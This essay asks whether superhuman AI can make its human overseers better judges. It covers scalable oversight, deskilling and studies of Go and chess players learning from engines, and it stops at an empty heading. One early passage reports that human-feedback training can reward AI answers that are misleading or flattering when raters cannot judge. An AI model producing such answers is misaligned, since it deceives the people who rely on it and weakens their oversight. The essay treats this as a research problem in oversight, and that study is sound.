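# Can superhuman AI make its human overseers better judges?

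## The question, and three ways a judge can be better

In human oversight of AI, a person, called the judge or overseer, checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct it, reject it or stop it. Oversight is easiest when the judge knows the task better than the AI does, but this is no longer true for a growing number of tasks. There is also more AI work to check, and people are still responsible for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

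### Why people supervise systems that outperform them

Part of the reason is that companies train language models with human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever the raters preferred. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, their ratings reward answers that merely look good, including misleading and flattering ones.

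AI agents carry out long tasks with little direction, and their mistakes can be damaging or impossible to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers cannot list every possible failure in advance, so some checking has to happen while the agent runs. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

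The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcome. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision can't keep up when the agent acts faster than a person can review or when the work lies outside the reviewer's expertise.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate well alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, which is the ability to provide models with reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human level. An older usage, which Bodkin and colleagues trace to 2016, concerned stretching limited human attention over a lot of AI training. The term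 therefore covers output that is too plentiful for people to check as well as output that is too hard for them to judge, and Jain and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for the second problem alone. These methods are still mostly plans, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production.

Nearly every method that Bowman and colleagues list gives the judge help from an AI. In the simplest, the judge questions the model in a chat. In debate, AIs argue for and against an answer and the judge decides. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to break a hard evaluation into smaller ones that people can manage. The reasoning is that if neither the judge nor any human expert can check the work alone, the extra ability has to come from the model being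 judged or another AI. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, however, the supervisor gets no help. Engineers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and see whether it ends up better than those labels.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call the resulting problem a dependency trap. People want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is still reliable there. Much therefore depends on whether years of work with a stronger system improve a person's judgement or weaken it. Mitchell and colleagues take the second view, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine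 fails.

### The long record of board games

AI that outperforms people at general work is too new to show how decades of working beside it affect a person, but chess and Go players have had stronger machines for longer. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, then won the rematch in May 1997 by two games to one with three draws (*Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match*, HISTORY.com Editors, 2009). In March 2016, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one.

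Players use the word "engine" for such programs, which both play and evaluate positions. TechSpot reports a rating of about 3653 for the chess engine Stockfish, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the strongest human player ever. Under the usual rating formula, the weaker side in such a mismatch would score about one point in a hundred games. This is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other.

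Go and chess are so useful here because so many of their games are on record. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that archives hold the complete move history of all major professional Go games. The chess site Lichess publishes every rated game its users have played, including more than 7 billion under standard rules.

Tournament players also compete without help. FIDE's *Article 11*, part of the laws of the international chess federation, forbids players to use notes or advice during a game, or to have any electronic device that officials have not approved. They study with engines at home and then sit down alone, so a tournament game shows what the player can do after the engine is gone. (Online games are weaker evidence here, because nobody can see what else is on the player's screen.)

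An engine also provides a scale for grading moves, because it assigns each position a probability of winning. If the engine's best move leads to a 55% chance and the player's move to 52%, the player has given up three percentage points. The less a move gives up, the higher its move quality. Choi and colleagues note that researchers can grade games from before the engine existed in the same way, which lets them compare play before and after it on the same scale.

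### Assisted accuracy, unaided skill and error detection

"Better at judging" can mean at least three things. Assisted accuracy is how often a person is right while the AI is helping. Unaided skill is how well the person decides without the AI. Error detection is the share of the AI's mistakes that the person catches. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, while a person working alone gets 80. If the person works with the AI and accepts every answer it gives, assisted accuracy rises to 90, but error detection is zero because the person caught none of the AI's 10 mistakes. After a year of this, the person may be out of practice and score only 75 alone.

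The arithmetic is worth a moment. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one and rejecting a right answer produces the wrong one. Assisted accuracy therefore equals 90, plus the errors the person catches, minus the correct answers the person wrongly overrules. Here are three imaginary people who work with the same AI, each of whom began at 80 alone:

| | AI errors caught (of 10) | Correct answers overruled (of 90) | Assisted accuracy | Later score alone |
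|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Checks, with many false alarms | 6 | 6 | 90 | 80 |
| Checks well | 6 | 1 | 95 | 84 |

The overseers in the top two rows have the same assisted accuracy, but only the one in the second row has a chance of stopping any of the AI's 10 mistakes. This difference doesn't matter if all 10 are trivial, but it does if one of them would delete a hospital's records.

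If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, a person who rejects everything catches all 10 errors but judges only 10 of the 100 outputs correctly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection uses both hits and false alarms to measure how well a person tells good output from bad, separately from how readily they object.

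The highest score the pair can reach depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person alone would be right on 8 of the 10 questions the AI gets wrong, and someone who always knew which answer to trust would score 98. If the person is also wrong on all 10, the pair can't score above 90 by choosing between the two answers, however carefully they choose. Researchers call it complementarity when the person and AI together do better than either alone, as in the bottom row.

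Many evaluations would miss most of this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers check only whether the pair does better than the person alone, and a person who accepts everything the AI says easily passes that test. Recchia and colleagues want a stricter test that compares the pair with simple deference to the AI, which would show that the same person has contributed nothing.

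Unaided skill matters because oversight plans often include what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls handover, where people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Learning researchers have warned for decades against judging unaided skill by results achieved with help. *Learning versus performance* (2015) describes performance during training as an often unreliable guide to lasting learning. Choi and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which makes its user faster and more accurate but may also weaken the user's arithmetic.

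*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to error detection. In its worked example, which uses assumed numbers rather than data, an organisation with a very good automated checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker runs. It stops paying for human practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff find only 21.5%. With a poorer checker, the organisation finds 86.8% of errors while the checker runs and 75% when it first fails. Detection therefore has to be measured both with the tool and without it.

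The invented case includes both overreliance, which is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting advice when it is right (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a slightly narrower definition of overreliance, counting only cases where a person had the right answer first and then gave it up. By that definition, the person who accepts everything would overrely in 8 cases instead of 10, if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

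Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill after a period of relying on a tool, here the fall from 80 to 75. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from never-skilling, where a learner fails to build the ability because the AI did the work, and from mis-skilling, where a person learns the AI's errors as if they were knowledge. Deskilling is also separate from overreliance, since a person can overrely on an AI without having lost any skill, or lose the skill and still be suspicious of everything the AI produces.

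### Choosing a move and judging one

Most studies of games measure how well players choose moves, but an overseer's job is to judge. Gan and Gan draw on a distinction between execution (producing a first version of some work) and evaluation (deciding whether that work is correct and fit for use).

Better play is some evidence of better judgement, because a strong player considers several moves and rejects most of them, and each rejection is a small act of judgement. But players mostly weigh moves they thought of themselves, and can settle for a safe one they understand. The overseer has to judge whatever the AI produced, which may be something no person would have considered.

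In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played the move now known as Move 37, which helped it win. Google DeepMind puts the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. Lee had to find a reply, whereas an overseer with a veto would have had to decide on the spot whether the move was a blunder. A Go move also comes with no argument in its favor, while a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

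### What each kind of study can show

To score any judgement, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight. Experimenters get around this by choosing tasks where someone does know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues develop a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants supervise the AI without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end. Exam questions with an answer key can replace the experts at lower cost. In games, researchers use the engine's evaluation as ground truth, but a player who copies the engine then scores well even where the engine is wrong.

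Records of professional Go and chess cover the most years and the highest skill, and they show how people play without help. They are weaker evidence of what caused any improvement. Nobody assigned engines to players at random, so self-selection can distort any comparison between users and non-users. For example, the first players to use engines may have been young, ambitious ones who would have improved anyway. Comparing all players before and after an engine's release avoids that problem, but other changes in the same years could also explain the difference.

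Randomised experiments remove self-selection because they assign the AI by chance. If the researchers later take the AI away and test everybody, they learn how it affected unaided skill. But these experiments are usually short, and a few hours or weeks of practice on an unfamiliar task is better evidence about never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill in the first place) than about how a decade of assistance affects an expert.

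Studies of doctors, programmers and mathematicians at work have the advantage of experienced people, real stakes and longer exposure to AI. But workplaces change in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI on skill. If a hospital introduces AI and its doctors then do worse without it than they did before, they may have lost skill, or they may be trying less hard or seeing different patients. Gan and Gan name both of these other explanations.

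Experiments in which people judge AI output with AI help come closest to oversight itself. The experimenter knows which outputs are wrong, and can count the errors participants catch and their false alarms. The results depend heavily on how often the AI errs. In some designs, as Recchia and colleagues describe, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a participant who always defers does badly. When the AI is right on most questions, it is hard to do better than deferring, and a participant who knows the AI's record has a reason to defer. Many of these experiments also end while participants still have the AI's help, so they can show whether the help improved participants' verdicts but not whether participants learned anything from it.

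## Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Before 2016, professionals had little to learn from computers. The best human players were rated about 3,800 on the Elo scale, while older programs such as Crazy Stone were rated below 2,000 (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, the journal version of their 2021 paper). Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo in all five games.

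AlphaGo completed its win on 15 March 2016, but Google DeepMind never released the program. Professionals got only records of its games, including 50 that AlphaGo had played against itself, which DeepMind published in May 2017. The records contained the moves but no explanations, so players argued about what the moves were for.

In February 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his program Leela with a deep-learning method similar to AlphaGo's. Choi and colleagues count this version as the first public engine stronger than any human. Leela Zero followed on 25 October with open source code, and developers soon built study tools on top of it. With a tool such as Lizzie, a player could load any position and see the engine's candidate moves, its estimate of the winning chances after each one, and its predicted continuation. Players could also try their own moves and see how the estimate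 changed.

These dates come close to a natural experiment, an outside change that researchers can use almost as if they had arranged it. Neither DeepMind nor Pascutto was responding to anything happening in professional play. DeepMind chose Go because it is so complex, and Pascutto, who had no interest in playing it, wanted to understand deep learning. Professionals play their matches without engines, so any improvement has to come from what they learned beforehand.

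### How an engine grades a move

Most of the Go studies grade a move by the winning chance it gives up. The engine picks its own move in the same position, and the researchers subtract:

gap = (winning chance after the engine's move) − (winning chance after the player's move)

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) calls this the Human-AI Gap. Choi and colleagues average the gap over the 15 moves a player makes in the first 30 moves of a game. Twelve moves with a gap of one percentage point each and three with a gap of six would average two points, close to the typical figure in their data. So this average can't distinguish a player who is slightly off all the time from one who makes a few bad mistakes.

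Shin, Kim and Kim check in two ways whether the gap tracks good play or only agreement with the engine. Across almost a million moves, winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88. A 13-year-old professional who later admitted using an engine to cheat in an online tournament game in 2020 had an average gap of 1.02 points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games.

Comparing winners and losers is the more useful check, because who won doesn't depend on the engine's evaluations. The relationship is weak, though, since the two groups differ by less than half a point, while individual moves vary by more than five.

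When a top Go engine disagrees with a professional about a move, the engine is usually right. According to *go lives*, the engine FineArt wins about 90% of its games against professionals even after giving them a two-stone head start, worth 18 or 19 points of territory. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, has beaten the engine KataGo 2–1 in a match at that handicap, but this was a surprise.

### After AlphaGo, and after Leela Zero

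*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) applied this measure to 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The mean loss per move was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of moves with large losses accounts for much of the total.

Play hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. After the release of Leela Zero, the gap fell markedly, but only in each player's first 50 moves (about the first 100 moves of the game). From a player's 51st move to the 140th, the curves from before and after the release coincide.

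Something other than the engines might have affected Korean Go at the end of 2017, so the 2020 version of the study compares professionals who had access to the engines with conscripts who did not. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players on a base could enter at most one tournament a month, and had neither the time nor the computer to study with an engine. The conscript group consists of players who spent at least six months in this situation, and the other group is everyone else. After the open-source engines came out, players with access improved by 0.278 points per move more than the conscripts (standard error 0.094). Between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, the estimated difference was only 0.076 (standard error 0.133), which could easily be chance.

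Military service might make players worse whether or not it cuts them off from engines. To test this, Shin, Kim and Kim looked at players who were serving in 2015, when no superhuman engine was available, and found no significant effect. But that estimate has a standard error of 0.090, so the test could have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which would be a substantial part of the 0.278.

The authors conclude that professionals learned from seeing an engine's reasoning and learned little from seeing its moves alone. The data on conscripts alone can't establish this, because the estimate for the AlphaGo period is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.19 points worse to 0.34 better, a range that includes 0.278. The trend for all players is stronger evidence, since it stays nearly flat until late 2017 and then improves.

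Even so, visible reasoning was only one of the things that changed. AlphaGo had left a limited set of finished games, whereas Leela Zero would evaluate any position a player entered, as often as the player liked. Players might improve by practising on thousands of positions with immediate feedback, even without understanding much of the reasoning. Only experiments that vary the explanation and hold the practice constant can separate the effects of the two. Players may also have needed a year or more to absorb ideas from AlphaGo's games.

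### Who gained, and how much it was worth

Choi and colleagues studied a wider group, 1,241 professionals from several countries, over the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 through 2019. Before Leela's February 2017 update, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30%. The calculation compares players with their own earlier games and adjusts for their opponents, so a change in who was playing doesn't explain the improvement.

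The improvement also built up gradually. Move quality was rising by 0.007 points per quarter before the update, and that rate increased by 0.116 afterwards. In the model, the gain is about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release and about 1.3 by the end of 2019. This pattern fits players improving through study, whereas a change in tournament rules, for example, would more likely have caused a jump.

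Players also made fewer bad mistakes. Choi and colleagues count an error when a player's winning chance has dropped by at least 10 percentage points since that player's previous move. The number of these errors fell by 33.7%, and the size of the worst mistake in a game fell by 21.9%. Errors of 10 points or more are rare in the opening to begin with, at roughly one per player every eight games.

Professionals who were under 27 when the engine came out improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Their rate of playing the engine's first choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more, but their rate of playing any of its top five choices rose by only 1.8 percentage points more. Studying the engine's recommendations would produce this pattern, and professional openings did grow more alike in these years. Weaker professionals gained only somewhat more than stronger ones. The loss per move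 fell by up to 49.3% in the bottom groups and by up to 44.8% in the top tenth.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group, since every professional could use an engine and nobody recorded who did. They use older players as a stand-in for people who used engines less. Because many older players did use engines, the comparison probably understates the effect. Young professionals might also have been improving faster for other reasons, but the two age groups' trends did not diverge before 2017.

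Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to AlphaGo and took up engines more slowly. The study also found no improvement after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older and much weaker program, so having a computer to practise against was apparently not enough.

By the engine's estimate, saving 0.756 percentage points on each of 15 moves raises a player's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points by move 30. The gain in actual wins is much smaller. In the data from Choi and colleagues, players whose opening moves were one point better on average won 2.6 percentage points more often. At that rate, an improvement of 0.756 points would mean about two extra wins per hundred games against opponents who had not improved. Measurement noise probably explains part of the gap. But the engine's estimate also reflects how well engines play the rest of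 the game, and people have another hundred or more moves in which to lose a small lead.

Younger players won 58.5% of their games against older players in 2017–2019, up from 53.1% in 2015–2016. In the study's regression, better opening moves account for only about 19% of the extra wins attributed to youth after the engine's release.

The gains also shrink quickly as the game goes on. The younger players' additional improvement averages 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had the most to learn in the opening, where there are too many possibilities to calculate and they used to rely on convention. A less flattering explanation is that openings repeat from game to game, so players can memorise them.

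### Seventy years of openings

The largest of these studies, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. A move's score is 100 minus the gap, so a move that gives up two points scores 98.

On this scale, professional openings barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply once superhuman engines appeared. The later rise is hard to attribute to ordinary progress, because professionals already had books, old games, study groups and prize money to motivate them throughout the earlier period.

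The authors think novelty is part of the explanation. In each game they look for the first move that makes the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in the database, and they call it the novel move. After 2016 and 2017 players reached this point earlier. The authors then ran a regression, which estimates how the score differs between novel and other moves, before and after the engines, while allowing for the player and the move number. It has three main coefficients:

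- 0.598 is the improvement in ordinary moves after the engines arrived.
- −0.608 is how much worse novel moves were than ordinary ones before the engines.
- 0.515 is the additional improvement in novel moves afterwards.

In the table, an ordinary move from before the engines counts as zero. A novel move from after the engines scores 0.505, the sum of all three values.

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
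|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | 0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | 0.505 |

Novel moves improved by 1.113 points, almost twice as much as ordinary moves. They were typically worse than ordinary moves before 2016, but only slightly worse after the engines became available.

This change can't account for much of the overall improvement, because each game has only one novel move among the 60 examined. Spread over all 60, the additional 0.515 points comes to less than 0.01 points per move, compared with a general improvement of about 0.6. Novelty could matter more if an unusual move leads to better play later, because the regression would count those later moves as ordinary. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

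### Had the players just memorised engine moves?

Professionals could in principle have produced all these results by memorizing the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this idea.

The first test excluded every move that matched KataGo's own choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves should not have improved if players were only copying, but their quality rose by a similar amount. The second test divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised the best answer to the exact position in front of them, yet quality still rose in moves 21 to 50. The third test covered only replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred line, which is where a memorised sequence would run out. These replies also improved.

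The other two tests concern novelty. In the first, novel moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from the engine's choice. The second added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. If professionals had been copying novelties from engines, many of their "new" moves should no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. However, at 60 moves per game, the added moves cover only 10,000 games, and professionals may have been copying from other engine games.

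A competitive Go player who trains with engines disputes most of this in the 2025 essay *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* The essay argues that the tests assume Go players memorise as chess players do. In chess, the whole board matters to the next move, and players memorise whole positions. Go players start in the corners and along the sides, which at first have little to do with each other, and they memorise local sequences, or joseki. Familiar corners can easily combine into a board that nobody has seen before. The essay shows a practice game that, from move 7, matched none of the 80,000 games in a database. Up to move 36, both players had made only moves that they had memorised in their local setting.

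If that is how people play, a new whole-board position at move 21 is not evidence that anybody is thinking for themselves. The tests with departures and discarded matches have a related problem. According to the essay, early in the game there are almost always more than ten moves that engines and people rate about equally, and strong players know them. So when an opponent picks the engine's fourth choice, the position is still familiar, and discarding exact matches with the first choice doesn't remove the other memorised moves.

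The essay also plays down the opening, estimating that a tournament game involves five to ten real decisions before move 60 and that these matter less than later ones. It interprets the 2021 Korean study as finding no improvement after move 60, and concludes that engines have had minimal impact on how well experts play. On this view, people copy patterns from the engine without understanding them well enough to use them when the game gets difficult.

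Some of the essay's evidence is personal. One of the author's acquaintances reached the top rank on a Go server and credited AI study, but the author looked through the games and concluded that this person was consulting an engine in every one. The author also feels a constant temptation to stop thinking while the engine is running, but knows of individual players who have clearly used AI to improve.

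The claim about move 60 is a misreading. Shin, Kim and Kim counted each player's moves separately, so the 50 moves in which they found improvement cover roughly the first 100 of the game. The mistake is understandable because the 2023 paper itself describes the earlier study as showing learning in moves 1 to 60. By move 100 a game is well into its middle phase, when local positions have become complex and interconnected, as the essay also says. Memorised corners are therefore unlikely to explain the entire gain, though they could explain most of it.

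The tests do not adequately account for joseki. A better test would compare each local arrangement of stones with earlier human and engine games, and measure whether players also improve where the arrangement is new. None of these studies does this. Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement when both players were young, which fits the essay's account quite well, because two players who had learned the same engine lines could follow them for longer.

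A player who improves by memorising moves still gets better at playing unaided, since they have to come up with each move alone. Memorisation would be less useful to someone overseeing an AI, because the problems they face may not repeat the way corner positions do in Go.

According to the essay, winning chance is also a flawed measure in itself, because it makes early mistakes look large and late ones small. White gets bonus points, known as komi, because Black moves first. On the author's computer, White's chance of winning on an empty board is 60% with 7.5 bonus points and 44% with 6.5, so one point of territory is worth 16 percentage points when the game is even. A player who is far behind can lose another point with almost no drop in winning chance, because that chance is already close to zero.

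The author accepts that this matters less when comparing the same stage of the game in different years, as these studies mostly do. But if both players now make smaller mistakes in the opening, their games should be closer to even when they reach the middle, where each lost point then lowers the chance of winning more than it used to. Professionals could be losing fewer points in the middle game than before 2016 and still show the same gap. The flat curves in the Korean data are therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than they appear.

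### More complicated games

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, published in October 2026, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues studied how interdependent the parts of the board have become in professional games after the opening. They used KataGo, which can forecast who will end up owning each point of the board. The researchers place an extra stone at random, see how the forecast shifts, and repeat this several times. If the forecasts for two parts of the board tend to shift together, those parts depend on each other, and the researchers draw a link between them that is stronger when the parts are close together.

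This produces a network of stone groups and contested areas. The network is summarised by its largest eigenvalue, called strategic tension, which grows as more parts of the network become strongly connected. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

The study measured tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, started to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now come close to Leela Zero.

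The early start weakens the case that AI caused the change. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincides with the first programs to use tree search, including Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found that a later version of Crazy Stone brought no benefit to opening moves. Something else may have started the trend, and if so, it may also explain part of the rise after 2016.

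Tension is highest in beginners' games, because beginners crowd their stones together and fight over everything, and it falls as amateurs get stronger. More tension therefore doesn't in itself mean better play. The study takes the rise in tension among modern professionals as a sign that their style has changed, since a general increase in skill should have lowered it. Professionals also don't seem to be copying where engines place their stones. The tournament engines in the study tend to play far from the previous move and avoid contact with enemy stones, while professionals since 2016 have moved slightly in the opposite direction.

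The study separately measures how well players handle these positions, counting as an error any move that loses at least three points of territory compared with KataGo's best move. In 200 professional games from after 2016, players made errors on 4.4% of moves while the game was still close, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament engines. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% around moves 80 to 150, and to nearly 15% around moves 170 to 190. The study lists complexity, tiredness and time pressure as possible reasons.

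Restricting the comparison to close games changes the result greatly. Over all positions, the engines appeared to make errors four times as often as the professionals, 21% against 5%. A winning engine will give up points to stay safe, and a losing one plays on with hopeless moves where a professional would resign. Using KataGo as the judge may also favour engines that work similarly, and the paper notes that certain arrangements of stones can mislead such programs.

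Despite its title, the study gives no error rates for professionals before 2016. It shows that professionals now play more complicated games and make more mistakes as those games go on, but earlier professionals may have made just as many mistakes in simpler positions, or more. Measuring the points lost to mistakes in close games from both periods, at the same level of tension, would show whether professionals now handle complexity better or are only more willing to play complicated games.

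## Chess players and four decades of engines

Go professionals went from having no useful engine to having a superhuman one in little more than a year, but in chess the same change took over a quarter of a century. The first chess computers on sale, in 1977, played like amateurs, and commercial engines didn't overtake the best players until the early to mid-2000s. Chess therefore has no single date separating play before and after engines, and the three main studies deal with this in different ways and reach different conclusions. One finds a modest gain from having engines, another finds slow improvement with no jump among the best players, and the third finds that an apparent gain disappears after a correction for motivation.

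### Western Europe and the Soviet Union

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) follows about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union through 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had almost no way to buy them until about 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive machine and a Western embargo kept out devices with microchips.

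Gaessler and Piezunka compare the rating gains of Western and Soviet players. Suppose Western players gained 30 points over some period and Soviet players gained 20. If better books and more tournaments helped both groups equally, the extra 10 points are due to something that only the West had. This reasoning holds only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Gaessler and Piezunka find no systematic difference between them before 1977. A Western advantage then appeared, grew during the 1980s and disappeared after 1989. Its disappearance is weaker evidence than its appearance, because the collapse of the Soviet Union changed much more than the supply of electronics.

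On average, living in a region with chess computers added about 11 Elo points to a player's rating (standard error 3). That gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

Training with a chess computer probably helped players more than the 11-point estimate suggests. The study's data show where players lived, but not whether they used a chess computer. In a manufacturer's survey from 1987, about 1.5 million of West Germany's roughly 9 million chess players owned one. Ownership was presumably more common among tournament players, but if only half of them trained with a machine, and only they benefited, each would have gained 22 points. Ratings also miss improvement that everyone shares, because they depend on results against other players. If all Western players improved equally, games among them would not change their average rating. Games between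 the two regions don't have this problem. In those games, access to chess computers raised a player's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, more than an 11-point rating advantage would normally produce.

The evidence on the moves themselves is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) players gave away per move. Players with access gave away 0.36 fewer, with a standard error of 0.30, so the difference could be due to chance. The early machines always opened the same way as White, which made them dull opponents, so people mostly trained by playing White against them. If the machines caused the improvement, it should be larger in games that people played as White. The improvement was 0.71 centipawns as White and 0.38 as Black, though chance could also explain that difference.

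### Who gained from weaker machines

The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on the market that year. A machine that a player can already beat rarely plays a move the player hadn't foreseen. As a check, Gaessler and Piezunka reran the analysis as though the machines had been 250 or 500 rating points stronger, and the pattern weakened.

Players also gained more if their country had few chess events. One standard deviation more events per player reduced the benefit by about a quarter. Players with access to the machines entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they were practising at home instead. The paper concludes that the machines made up for a shortage of human training partners. The machines also seem to have kept the gap between players from growing as much. Among players active throughout the 1980s, the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7 points in the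 West and by 15 in the Soviet Union.

For most of this period, the machines were weaker than the world's best players, who had little to gain from them. But by the 1980s, a tournament player rated 1,900 could buy a machine that played better than they did. The study is therefore evidence about learning from a machine stronger than its user, even though none of the machines was superhuman in the usual sense.

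Gaessler and Piezunka also looked at blunders. A machine doesn't get tired or distracted, so people who train with one may get less practice at punishing careless mistakes. In games between the two regions, a blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and about 30 points for those with it. *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, a plain-language summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes players who trained with computers as worse at recognising and exploiting human errors.

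That description goes further than the data, which show who won but not who noticed the blunder. Players with access were also 7.7 points more likely to win when the opponent did not blunder, and about 5 points more likely when the opponent did. They may have gained less from a blunder because they needed it less.

### The best players from 1985 to 2021

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) covers the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 for each year from 1985 to 2021. Stockfish graded more than 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. The main measure is accuracy, a score out of 100 for a whole game, based on how much winning probability the player's moves gave up. The study leaves out fast games, the first ten moves of each game (which players at this level know by heart) and everything after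 move 60.

According to the paper's abstract, the quality of decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, but the fitted curves are less even. The top 20 played at about the same level from 1985 until the middle or late 1990s, improved until the early 2010s, levelled off, and then got worse in 2020 and 2021. The overall improvement was small. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose by only about 2%. In 2020, Strittmatter and colleagues had reported a rise of more than 8% for the same years, but they studied only world champions and their opponents.

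To find sudden changes, Bilalić and colleagues fitted models with and without a break in the trend and estimated the date of any break from the data. The clearest break was among juniors, whose play jumped around 1999 and kept improving. Nearly all the estimates for that date fall between 1998 and 2000. The top 20 show no break in accuracy. Their rate of matching Stockfish has an estimated break in about 1986, but the data had hardly begun by then. The over-65s improved from the mid-2010s, although so few of them had played in earlier years that the change may only reflect better data.

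The paper's introduction makes a much stronger claim, that play improved markedly in the late 1990s and again in the late 2010s, when neural-network engines arrived. The reported results don't support the later date. DeepMind published the first games of AlphaZero, its neural-network chess program, in December 2017, and players could run the similar Leela Chess Zero themselves from 2018. Neither the top 20 nor the juniors played better afterwards.

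Engines may have helped the juniors in 1999, but those engines were not superhuman. On the rating list the study uses, the best publicly available engine reached 2712 in 2002, about the level of the top human player in 1985. It reached 2872, the highest human rating in the study, in 2006. Top juniors were about 200 points weaker than the top 20, so many of them probably had an engine at home by 1999 that was stronger than they were. This would fit the finding from Western Europe that a machine helps players it can beat. But young players were also getting the internet at the time, which gave them databases of games and strong opponents from other countries. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for this period "largely circumstantial".

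The same caution applies to the 0.75 correlation between the best engine's rating and the accuracy of the top 20 players. Two things that both rise over 37 years will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. All the top players had access to the same engines, so there is no comparison group.

### Why neural networks made no visible difference

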